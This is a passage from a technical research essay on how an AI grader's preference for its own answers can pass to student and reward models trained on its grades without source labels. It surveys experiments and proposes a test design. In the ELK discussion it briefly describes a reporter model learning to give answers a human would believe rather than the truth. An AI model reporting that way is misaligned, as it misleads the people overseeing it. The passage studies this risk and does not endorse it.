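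The label effect needs a separate explanation, because a label doesn't change how predictable the selection itself is. The effect also depends on the setting. When Ansari and colleagues showed their medical judges the names of all eight models, self-preference fell slightly. Those judges ranked long answers side by side and may not have recognized their own names, whereas Chae and colleagues showed their judges one selection at a time and told them directly that it was their own.

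### Three kinds of source preference

Together, these experiments suggest that the source of an answer can affect its grade in three ways:

- A *label-driven* preference depends on what the grader reads about the source. The same answer gets a different grade under a different label.
- A preference based on *inferred authorship* depends on the grader's own conclusion, from the text, about who wrote the answer. This is what Panickssery and colleagues propose.
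- A *feature-driven* preference depends on properties of the text that happen to be more common in one source's answers, such as predictable wording, a cautious opening or a particular mistake. The grader would reward them in anyone's answer.

If A gives its own answers an extra half point, all three may contribute. In simplified form, its grade for an answer $y$ is

$$g(y)=q(y)+\lambda L+\rho\,\pi(y)+\phi f(y),$$

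where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $L$ is 1 if a label names A as the author and 0 otherwise, $\pi(y)$ is the probability A assigns to having written the text, and $f(y)$ measures features that A likes beyond their contribution to quality. Swapping labels while keeping the text the same reveals $\lambda$, although a convincing label may also change what A concludes about authorship.

Separating $\rho$ from $\phi$ is harder, because $\pi$ and $f$ both depend on the text. One way is to use imperfect imitations. Suppose B copies A's cautious openings, but A can still tell that the text isn't its own. A would give B the bonus if its preference depends on features, but not if it depends on inferred authorship. The imitation has to be imperfect because A couldn't tell a perfect one from its own text.

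The evidence is strongest for label-driven preference, because Chae and colleagues changed only the label. Several findings support feature-driven preference, such as judges giving higher grades to predictable text and penalizing mistakes less when they make the same ones, but most of these findings are correlational. Inferred authorship is also possible, but none of these experiments clearly separates it from the other two. Blind grading sets $L$ to zero but leaves $\pi(y)$ and $f(y)$ in the grade.

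## How a student can learn a preference for a source it is never shown

Developers who can't make a grader impartial may still hope to keep the student from learning its preference. In the running example, they deleted the column that records which model wrote each answer. If A used that column to decide which answers got the extra half point, the student has no information that predicts the bonus, so the bonus should look random.

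### Errors that average out

The argument for withholding the source is that random errors tend to cancel out over many grades. If nothing in the student's inputs separates the answers that A overrates from those it underrates, a student that learned only from A's grades grades more accurately than A does.

Burns and colleagues demonstrated this effect and its limit with simple classifiers that answered science questions using a language model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of its errors. The student copied many of them and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third, they added random flips to the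 labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's labels had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

A 2025 Alignment Forum post on weak-to-strong generalization compares such a student to a reader learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and so learns as if someone had corrected most of the typos. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a more general condition, that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. If A's and B's answers looked the same, a student that raised its scores for A's answers would have to wrongly raise them for B's too.

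Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes contest entries that propose similar schemes for the harder problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally. In the contest's main example, one model predicts what a camera will show, and its internal state contains information about whether a thief has stolen a diamond. A second model, the reporter, reads that internal state and is trained on human answers to questions about the diamond. The danger is that the reporter learns to give the answers that a person watching the camera would believe.

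Some entrants proposed compressing the internal state so that it can still be used to answer the questions but no longer reveals what a person would believe. The organizers replied that the compression step could compute what a person would believe and pass on only that. Others proposed showing the reporter random parts of the state. This fails if the person's belief depends on much less of the state than the truth does, because any part large enough to reveal the truth would also reveal the belief.

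Graded answers have the same problem. A student may need the whole answer to judge its quality, but a classifier can correctly identify which of five models wrote it about half the time from the first token alone.

Withholding the source therefore works only if the student can't infer it from the remaining inputs. Single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions can meet this condition, but essays usually don't, because their style can reveal the source. Topic can reveal it too, for example if source A answered the math questions and source B the history questions. If A wrote most of the best answers, quality would also be a clue, and no one could remove that clue without also removing what the student is supposed to learn.

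### How much of the preference gets through

The calculation below is new, not quoted from a paper, and shows what happens when the inputs reveal the source only partly. Let $x$ be everything the student sees, here the question and the answer. Let $s$ be 1 if the favored source wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the size of the source preference. The grade is

$$g=q(x)+b\,s+\varepsilon,$$

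where $q(x)$ is the quality of the answer and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero for every combination of text and source. The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The favored source gets the same bonus $b$ on every answer.
- The text determines the quality of the answer.
- The student minimizes squared error, has unlimited data and can fit any pattern.
- The student later grades the same mix of answers as it saw in training.

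For any text, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average grade of such texts:

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid x]=q(x)+b\,P(s=1\mid x).$$

The student can't add $b$ for a label it doesn't see, so it adds $b$ times the probability that the favored source wrote the text. Call this probability $P$, and let $p$ be the proportion of all answers that the favored source wrote. The average of $P$ is $\mathbb{E}[P^2]/p$ over the favored source's answers and $(p-\mathbb{E}[P^2])/(1-p)$ over the others. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by $b$ gives the gap that the student reproduces beyond any difference in quality:

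$$b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[P^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)}=b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in source that the text accounts for. If text and source are independent, $P$ equals $p$ for every answer and the gap is zero. The student then scores every answer too high by $bp$ but favors no source. If the text fully determines the source, $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the student reproduces all of $b$.

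Suppose the two sources are equally common and the best possible classifier identifies the source with accuracy $a$. The share depends on both $a$ and how the uncertainty is spread over the answers. If every answer is equally uncertain, $P$ takes only the values $a$ and $1-a$, and the share is $(2a-1)^2$. If the classifier can be certain about some answers and can only guess on the rest, the share is $2a-1$. In every other case, the share is between these two values.

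For $b$, take 0.42 points, the difference between the average scores that Chae and colleagues' judges gave their own selections under the two labels.

| Attribution accuracy | Share if all answers are equally uncertain | Share if answers reveal everything or nothing | Gap in the student's scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73.5% | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.39 to 0.40 |

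GPT-4 picks out its own summary from a pair with 73.5% accuracy, while a classifier trained to tell two large models apart typically reaches 98%. How much the text reveals to the student is what matters here, whether or not A can recognize its own answers.

If the source can be identified with 73.5% accuracy and all answers are equally uncertain, the student adds 0.31 points to answers that look like A's and 0.11 points to those that look like B's. But 26.5% of each source's answers look like the other's, so A's answers get an average bonus of 0.26 points and B's get 0.16. Uncertainty therefore reduces the gap twice, because the student gives the two kinds of answer more similar bonuses and because some of the larger bonuses go to B's answers. At 98% accuracy, both reductions are small.

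The accuracy of an actual classifier gives only a lower limit on the share, $(2a-1)^2$, because a better classifier might find more clues. The share also depends on the mix of sources. With the same two-valued clue, the shares fall from 0.22 to 0.09 and from 0.92 to 0.81 when the favored source writes only a tenth of the answers. A less capable student can also reproduce less. If it can represent quality exactly but can only approximate the source by a weighted sum of word frequencies, the share is the fraction of the variation in $s$ that such a sum explains.

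The proposal's premise would have held in Chae and colleagues' experiment. Half of their labels were false, so the text gave no information about which label the judge had seen, and a student trained on the judge's scores could not have learned the labels' effect. If the labels had all been true and the sources' texts were easy to tell apart, the student could have learned nearly all of the effect from the text.

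### When the grader reacts to the text

This calculation treats the bonus as something that depends on a label. It therefore applies only to the label-driven part of a source preference. In the notation used earlier, with $\pi(y)$ for A's own inference about authorship and $f(y)$ for features that it happens to like, the best prediction from the text is

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid y]=q(y)+\lambda\,P(L=1\mid y)+\rho\,\pi(y)+\phi f(y).$$

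Hiding the label from the student only replaces $L$ with a probability. The terms $\pi(y)$ and $f(y)$ enter the prediction unchanged, because A computes them from the same text that the student reads. If A graded without seeing the label, deleting the source column removes none of A's preference, because that preference never depended on the label.

Suppose A adds 0.5 points to any answer with a cautious opening, and 80% of A's answers and 20% of B's have one. A's answers then gain 0.3 points more than B's on average. A student that learns to reward cautious openings reproduces the full 0.3-point gap, even though the opening identifies the source only 80% of the time. Now suppose A instead adds 0.3 points to any answer labeled with its name, and the opening is the student's only clue to the source. The student then reproduces 36% of the gap, or about 0.11 points.

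When A infers authorship, it may mistake a related model's answers for its own and favor them. Those mistakes affect its grades, so the student can learn to favor the related model too. Some of A's inferences may vary randomly between runs, and that variation averages out.

The student can learn the preference without representing "A wrote this" anywhere in its weights. In the example, it learns a rule about openings. Even if the bonus depends on the label, the student could learn thousands of small adjustments for words, punctuation and structure that together track the probability that A wrote the answer. Asking the student who wrote an answer is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned the preference.

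### What a limited number of grades can teach

A more serious objection is that real students have limited data. Nobody tells the student which answers got the bonus, so it has to find the signature from noisy grades alone. Suppose grades for equally good answers have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point and the bonus is 0.42 points. Even someone who knew an answer's exact quality could then guess its source from the grade with only 58% accuracy.

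*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that the underlying structure of the data may be easier to learn than the labeler's biases. This is plausible here because, if quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it accounts for 68% of the variance in grades and the bonus for only about 1.3%. The student therefore gains much more by learning quality than by learning the bonus.

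A student might therefore learn quality first and the bonus later, if at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzed a small neural network that learned from the labels of a simpler one. When data were abundant, the student corrected errors in those labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. Developers could try to stop training in time, but they would need grades without the bonus to know when. New grades from A contain the same bonus, so a student measured against them would appear to improve as it learned the bonus.

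How much data the bonus requires depends on what the student already knows. In the easiest case, there is one known feature that splits the $n$ answers into equal halves, and the student only has to estimate how much the average grade differs between them. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the feature identifies the source perfectly, the halves differ by 0.42 points, and about 90 answers are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If the feature is right 73.5% of the time, the difference is 0.20 points and about 410 answers are needed. At 54% accuracy, about 14,000 are needed.

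An unknown feature takes more data to detect for two reasons. One is that some features with no real effect will seem to have one by chance. With the 2,000 answers in the running case, the standard error is 0.045 points. Among 10,000 unrelated features with no real effect, the largest difference will be about four standard errors, or 0.18 points. A real difference of 0.42 points would be well above that, but one of 0.20 points would barely exceed it.

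The other reason is that a signature can consist of many weak habits, none of them noticeable alone. Fitting weights for $k$ features by ordinary least squares adds an average squared error of about $k\sigma^2/n$ to the student's predictions. Even if the features together identify the source perfectly, the bonus accounts for a variance of only $b^2/4$, or 0.044. Using the features therefore reduces the student's overall error only when $n$ is above roughly $23k$, or 23,000 answers for 1,000 features.

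So a student trained from scratch may well miss the preference in a dataset of a few thousand grades. But if a pretrained student already represents A's style as a single pattern, learning the preference is much more like learning from one known feature than from a thousand unknown ones, and a few hundred grades could be enough. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned these errors much faster than they learned the errors of a weak model.

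Their finding that larger students copied fewer errors is only partly reassuring. They warn that their strong models may not have learned the features needed to imitate weak models, and that future models will probably be much better at predicting human judgments. Similarly, a student that has read a lot of A's text will probably be better at predicting A's style. The Alignment Forum post also argues that a strong enough student with enough data should eventually learn its teacher's errors.

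### Redundant encoding

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe the same problem in decisions about people and call it *redundant encoding*. A system that ignores a protected attribute such as sex or race can still discriminate if other information is practically equivalent to it. In their example, deleting the fields for a person's sex and the sex they are interested in from a social media profile almost surely doesn't hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had found that his male friends' sexual preferences reveal it. Redlining, the denial of financial services to certain neighborhoods because of who lives there, is an older form of the same practice. Dwork and colleagues add that such encodings "need not be explicitly known or recognized as such" to have a discriminatory effect.

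Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this in a setup close to the student's. They changed favorable labels to unfavorable ones for a disadvantaged group, then trained classifiers without the group attribute. They tested the classifiers on unaltered labels and compared how often people in each group who deserved a favorable result got one. The table shows the gap between the groups in this rate. Its second column gives the probability that a classifier using the remaining inputs ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance.

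| Dataset and attribute | How well the inputs reveal the group | Gap with correct labels | Gap with all favorable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Violent crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

(For the X-rays, the "favorable" label is a correctly detected illness, which gives the patient access to care.)

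The classifiers learned most of the bias without receiving the group as an input when the other inputs revealed it, but the gap barely grew when those inputs revealed little about the group. The datasets differ in other ways, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most closely related to the group one at a time. The bias then had less effect on both datasets for which they show this test, income and employment.

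In the two datasets with weak clues, the advantaged group's results also got worse. The calculation above predicts this pattern, because a student that can't tell who received the bonus or penalty spreads the effect over everyone instead of removing it.

### Correcting with a guessed source

Developers might try to correct the student's scores by guessing the source of each answer and adjusting for it. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, for predictions about people whose group is unknown. They aimed for *demographic parity*, meaning that predictions are statistically independent of the group. Estimating the group and then applying a correction designed for the true group generally failed to achieve this, and in their demonstration the gap between the true groups remained.

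Average scores can be equal across guessed sources but unequal across true ones. Suppose 80% of A's answers have a cautious opening and 80% use spaced dashes, while both figures are 20% for B. Within each model's answers, the two habits are unrelated. A student that uses both clues reproduces 53% of a label-driven bonus. The developers guess the source from the opening alone and shift the scores until the two guessed groups have the same average. Within each group, A's answers still use spaced dashes more often and so score higher on average. The correction leaves 17% of the original bonus, or 0.07 points if $b$ is 0.42, but a check based on the guessed source would show no gap.

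A classifier's guess about the source, made from the answer, also adds no information for an ideal student that sees the answer itself. Generali Lince and colleagues note that the probability of the true group (here, the source) given the inputs and such a guess is the same as the probability given the inputs alone. Deleting a column of guessed sources therefore leaves just as much information about the source in the text. The best predictor that satisfies demographic parity without seeing the group uses that probability, so it has to infer the group to correct for it. Parity would also be the wrong goal for grading if one model writes better answers, because it would remove that difference along with the favoritism.

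Developers who know the true source of each answer could show it to the student during training, so that the student learns the bonus as an effect of the label, and then give every answer the same label when they use the student. In principle, this completely removes a preference driven by the label. It works poorly when the source is almost certain from the text, because the student can then attribute the bonus to the style as easily as to the label. It also has no effect on a preference that A formed by reading the text.

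## Evidence from trained students and reward models

In theory, a student that sees only questions and answers can learn most of a grader's source preference if the text reveals the source. A direct test would train a student, without source labels, on the scores of a grader with a known source preference, then measure whether the student favors the same source among new answers of equal quality. Each study below covers only part of this design, so the evidence is indirect.

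A student can also favor a source for reasons unrelated to the grades, so finding such a preference doesn't show that it came from the grader. For example, a reward model's *starting model*, the language model that developers fine-tuned to build it, may already favor certain kinds of text.

### Copying a weak supervisor's errors

The best-known evidence against imitation is that the larger students of Burns and colleagues agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. The researchers had converted 22 language tasks into questions with two possible answers, so a student that disagreed with a wrong label was right. The finding therefore means that larger students correctly answered more of the questions their supervisors had labeled wrongly, perhaps because they knew more. Knowing a subject helps a student reject a false answer, but it is less help in avoiding an extra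 half point for A, which the student can add without getting any fact wrong.

The students also copied some of the supervisor's errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.2=62\%$ of cases. With unrelated errors, agreement always stays below the accuracy of a supervisor that beats chance, so higher agreement means the two share errors. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes anyway, so shared errors don't prove copying.

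Changes during training are better evidence of copying. Students that were much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 points.

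Burns and colleagues also found that errors that were harder for the student to imitate led to better generalization. Even with easy errors, adding a *confidence loss* could help. This training term rewards the student for confident predictions, including ones that contradict the labels. Students trained this way copied fewer mistakes. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the confidence loss raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about half to nearly 80%. It might not help against a source preference, though, because it strengthens whatever preferences the student already has, which could include one for A's style.

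Students recovered less of the gap in reward modeling than in any other setting. They did better when first trained to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, ignoring the ratings. Even with this step, and with training stopped at the ideal point, they recovered only about 30% to 40% of the gap. In the running case, the same step would also teach the student how A and B write.

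### Why a source preference may be easier to copy

To copy a small model's mistakes, a student has to predict which questions the small model gets wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is difficult for pretrained models, at least with limited data. A preference for text from one source is a simpler rule to learn, especially if the student already represents that source's style.

Reward models can learn a systematic error if it affects enough of their data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models on deliberately reversed preferences. On most of their tests, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The three models scored 42.0%, 21.9% and 6.1%. Reward models trained from the same starting model on the original preferences scored between about 50% and 64%.

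A score of 6.1% means that the reward model could usually tell which answer was good but followed the reversed labels and rated it below another answer. However, reversed labels are a much stronger signal than a small bonus. In the earlier example, an extra 0.42 points for one source accounted for only about 1.3% of the variance in grades. The reversed labels show that students can learn a systematic error, but not that they would detect one as small as that bonus.

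### How accurate grades can create a source preference

A student can learn to favor a source even when every grade is correct. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that choose products, hotels and research papers for users. The sources are websites, such as Amazon and Expedia, rather than language models.

The researchers fine-tuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose between two products. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In each of the 5,000 training pairs, the preferred response chose the product that better met the user's request. They replaced the real shops with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often one of them, the target, had the better product. Then they tested the models on pairs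 of products that met the request equally well. They also ran the experiment with Amazon as the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as the other shop.

| How often the target had the better product in training | Invented target chosen in the test (%) | Amazon chosen in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50 | 53.7 to 62.7 |
| 50% of pairs | About 50 | 49.7 to 51.9 |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1 to 75.1 | 78.0 to 82.5 |
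| 20% of pairs | 24.5 to 28.5 | 17.7 to 25.3 |

The name of the shop is useful to a model that isn't sure which product is better. If the target has the better product in 80% of pairs, and the name and the products count as independent evidence, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{target is better})}{P(\text{other is better})}=\text{evidence from the products}+\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}.$$

When the products give no evidence, the probability based on the name alone is 80%. A model that could judge the products with certainty would not need the name. The preference can therefore come from a reasonable inference that the model keeps making in cases where it no longer holds.

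In the running example, suppose A's answers really are better than B's in 80% of pairs. A student could then learn to favor A even from an impartial grader. Deleting the source column would prevent this only if the student couldn't recognize A's answers from their text.

Song and colleagues did not test that step, because their models saw the names of the shops. A style consists of many cues, each weaker than a name, so a student might rely on style less or take longer to learn it. The labels also followed quality, so the experiment did not test the effect of biased grades. But only the link between source and quality varied, so the experiment is strong evidence that preference training can create a source preference.

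The experiment also suggests that training on balanced pairs can reduce a preference that a student already has. All three models favored Amazon before training, and afterward they chose it close to 50% of the time.

### Reward models and the text of related models

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without source labels, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. To look for preferences for particular language models, they had reward models rank answers by eight language models to each of 977 prompts. They did not control for answer quality, but they compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality affect all the rankings alike.

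Reward models ranked text from their own starting model, or from models in the same family, higher than other reward models did. The reported preference was slight but statistically significant. Part of it could come from reward models overlooking mistakes they share with their starting models.

The preference data had a separate effect. Malik and colleagues used two collections. One contains 270,000 comparisons for training Tulu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For these, GPT-4o chose between answers from many models, including an early version of Tulu. The other collection, from Skywork, has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. Reward models trained on the Tulu data favored Tulu's text more than those trained on the Skywork data did. The starting model still had an effect when the researchers looked at each collection separately.

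The effect of the Tulu data is the observation closest to the running case. In both, a language model grades answers, and a student that learns from its choices without source labels ends up favoring one source. But with the Tulu data, the favored source is not the grader, and Malik and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4o favored Tulu's text more than its quality warranted.

Another, simpler explanation is that Tulu's developers used the same preferences to train a later version of Tulu. If GPT-4o gives higher grades to clearly structured answers, for example, Tulu has learned to write them and the reward model has learned to reward them. The reward model would then favor Tulu's answers even if GPT-4o had graded every answer fairly. Alternatively, Tulu's answers may have been better on average in the training data, so their style became a shortcut, as the shop names did.

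### Rewards for a particular model's style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for source preferences without relying on who had written an answer. They measured how much an answer resembles a certain model's text, then tested whether the resemblance correlates with the reward. For a model $m$, let $s_m(y)$ be the log-probability it gives an answer $y$, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The measure of resemblance is

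$$\Delta_m(y)=s_m(y)-\operatorname{median}_{k\neq m}\,s_k(y),$$

where $k$ runs over the other models in a panel of ten. Subtracting the median removes most of what makes a text predictable to every model. If $m$ gives an answer −0.40 per byte and the median of the other models is −0.50, the answer resembles $m$'s text by 0.10.

The researchers scored 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts with five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. Across the ten styles, the average size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The strongest single correlation, 0.37, accounts for about 14%. The table shows the correlations for four of the ten styles.

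| Reward model | Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama-3.1-8B style | Qwen3-8B style | Qwen3-0.6B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

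All five reward models gave the highest rewards to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, although none started from that model. If the starting model determined the favored style, the two Llama-based reward models should have favored Llama's style clearly more than the others did. In the column for that style, they averaged 0.15 and the two Qwen-based models averaged 0.135. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower rewards to text that resembled Qwen3-0.6B's.

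These figures are consistent with the slight lean that Malik and colleagues found, but they suggest that something other than the starting model matters more. Fein and colleagues point out that Qwen, Llama and Gemma models wrote many of the answers in public preference data. They think reward models may have learned to reward styles that were common in their training data, but they did not vary that data to test this.

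Answer quality may explain some of the correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style, but not all of it. Qwen2.5-7B is fairly capable for the panel, so answers that resemble its text may simply be better. The correlations with the style of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B were negative for all five reward models, which fits this explanation. But the correlations for Gemma-3-12B were only between −0.09 and 0.01, even though it is larger and newer than Qwen2.5-7B.

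Fein and colleagues calculated one correlation over the answers to all prompts, so differences between types of prompt could also produce a correlation. If a reward model scores programming answers higher than poems, and Qwen predicts code especially well, resemblance to Qwen will correlate with reward even if the reward model doesn't score answers in Qwen's style higher than other answers to the same prompt. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would remove this effect.

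Developers have a reason to choose a reward model related to the assistant they want to train. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an early version of Tulu, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. It scored between 59.5 and 60.7 after training with the better reward models built on Tulu using Tulu's preference data. Reward models built on Llama's finished assistant had done better on RewardBench 2, but Tulu scored only 54.5 to 56.4 after training with them. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could explain part of the related reward models' advantage.

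A fixed bonus for Tulu's text wouldn't affect this training much, because the reward model only compares Tulu's answers with each other. But a reward for resembling Tulu's usual style would make that style more uniform, because training would favor the most typical answers.

### Preferences inherited from the starting model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined what reward models inherit from the models they are built on. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared how the models ranked words related to *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", and words related to *communion*, such as "love" and "friends".

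Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Different training data can't fully explain them, because earlier work by some of the same researchers found a similar split between two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data from different starting models. The Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

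The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to these words before post-training. They also trained their own reward models from both starting models, using the same data and settings for each, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of data. They call the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models "surprisingly durable".

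Christian and colleagues did not study source preferences, but their mathematics suggests how a reward model could inherit one. Any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define an *implicit reward*, which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second through fine-tuning:

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and $\beta$ sets the scale. If $\pi_2$ is A and $\pi_1$ is B, the average of the logarithm over A's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A from B, which is never negative, while the average over B's answers is never positive. The average implicit reward is therefore at least as high for A's answers as for B's.

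Suppose the scores of a reward model built on A include 1% of this logarithm. With a divergence of 0.05 per token in both directions, a 300-token answer by A would gain 0.15 points on average, and one by B would lose 0.15. Christian and colleagues scored only single words, so it is an open question whether reward models' scores for full answers include such a component.

How long an inherited preference lasts probably depends on the training data. The preference for Amazon nearly disappeared when Song and colleagues trained on pairs in which the shop's name clearly did not predict which product was better. Ordinary preference data may contain little that contradicts a preference for "Freedom" over "Love", so training on it would not remove that preference.

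### Learning from a model's answers instead of its grades

A student trained on a judge's answers can also pick up features that the judge favors. Li and colleagues call this *preference leakage*. They trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. The three large models then judged pairs of these copies on two benchmarks.

Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the copy trained on model $i$'s answers. The leakage score for two large models $i$ and $j$ is

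$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-\overline{W}_i}{\overline{W}_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-\overline{W}_j}{\overline{W}_j}\right),$$

where $\overline{W}_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give copy $i$. The score compares judges on the same copy, so a copy that is simply better doesn't raise it. If each judge gives its own copy 62% of the wins and the other copy 38%, the score is 24%.

| Models that wrote the training answers and judged | Score with Mistral-7B (%) | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B (%) |
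|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Every large score involves Gemini. When the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they hardly favored the copies trained on their own answers. A plausible explanation is that these two models reward similar features, so they score both copies equally. Judges may also differ in knowledge and standards, in which case a copy does well with its own judge because it has learned to give the kind of answer that judge rates highly.

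The leakage increased when the judge's answers made up more of the training data and when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote them. It was strongest in the smallest students, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as format. Similarly, smaller students have been found to copy more of a supervisor's errors, although the students in Li's study learned from answers instead of grades.

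These students write answers rather than grade them, so the experiment doesn't show that they favor the judge's text when scoring. It still matters for the running case because developers often start a reward model from an assistant trained on other models' answers. If that assistant learned from A's answers, the reward model is familiar with A's style before it trains on any of A's grades.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

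A decisive experiment would give a student a source preference of known size and then reverse it. Researchers would collect answers by A and B to several thousand questions, with A's answer better on half of them and B's on the other half, so that the source doesn't predict quality. Several people who don't know the sources would grade each answer, and the average would be its reference grade. The researchers would then train students that see only the question and the answer, each on a different version of the grades.

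| Student | Grades used for training |
|---|---|
| Fair | The reference grades |
| Pro-A | The reference grades, plus a bonus $b$ for A's answers |
| Pro-B | The reference grades, plus the same bonus for B's answers |
| Random | The reference grades, plus the same bonus for a random half of the answers |
| Real grader | A's own scores, given without source labels |

All students would then score answers by A and B to new questions. Let $G$ be a student's average score for A's answers minus its average for B's. The share of the bonus that the students learned is

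$$U=\frac{G_{\text{pro-A}}-G_{\text{pro-B}}}{2b}.$$

Both students start from the same model and score the same answers. Any real difference in quality between A and B, and any preference the students had before training, is therefore part of both gaps and cancels out.

The preference that comes from the starting model is also worth measuring. It equals $G_{\text{fair}}-Q$, where $Q$ is the gap between A and B in the reference grades for the test answers. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 points, $Q$ is 0.05, and the gaps are 0.55 for the pro-A student, −0.25 for the pro-B student and 0.15 for the fair student. The students then learned 80% of the bonus, and the starting model contributed a preference of 0.10 points for A.

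A classifier trained to identify the source of the same answers would show how much of the bonus a student should learn. If the classifier is right 98% of the time, an ideal student should learn at least 92% of the bonus. A real student may underestimate all differences, so researchers should also check how strongly its scores respond to quality. If a student reproduces 80% of a difference in quality and 80% of the bonus, it has learned both equally well.

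The random student is a control. If errors unrelated to the source average out, its gap should match the fair student's. Another control would be to repeat the experiment with single-letter answers, chosen so that both sources give each letter equally often. The text then couldn't reveal the source, so $U$ should be close to zero.

An artificial bonus depends only on the source, while A's real preference may also depend on features of the text. For the student trained on A's scores, the equivalent measure is

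$$U_{\text{real}}=\frac{G_{\text{real}}-G_{\text{fair}}}{G_A-Q},$$

where $G_A$ is the gap in A's own scores for the test answers. If A's scores differ from the reference grades because A knows more than the human graders, this measure would count that difference as a preference. Questions with checkable answers would reduce the problem.

With a bonus of 0.5 points and 1,000 test questions, if the difference between a student's scores for the two answers varies by about 1 point from question to question, the standard error of $U$ would be about 0.045. Training runs also differ, so each condition needs several runs. The starting models should include one related to A, one related to B and one related to neither.

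The researchers should also vary student size and the number of grades, and measure $U$ several times during training. If students learn quality first and the bonus later, $U$ will rise after their accuracy levels off. If $U$ increases with student size, the drop in agreement that Burns and colleagues observed does not extend to source preferences.

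## Changing the answers so that they no longer reveal their source

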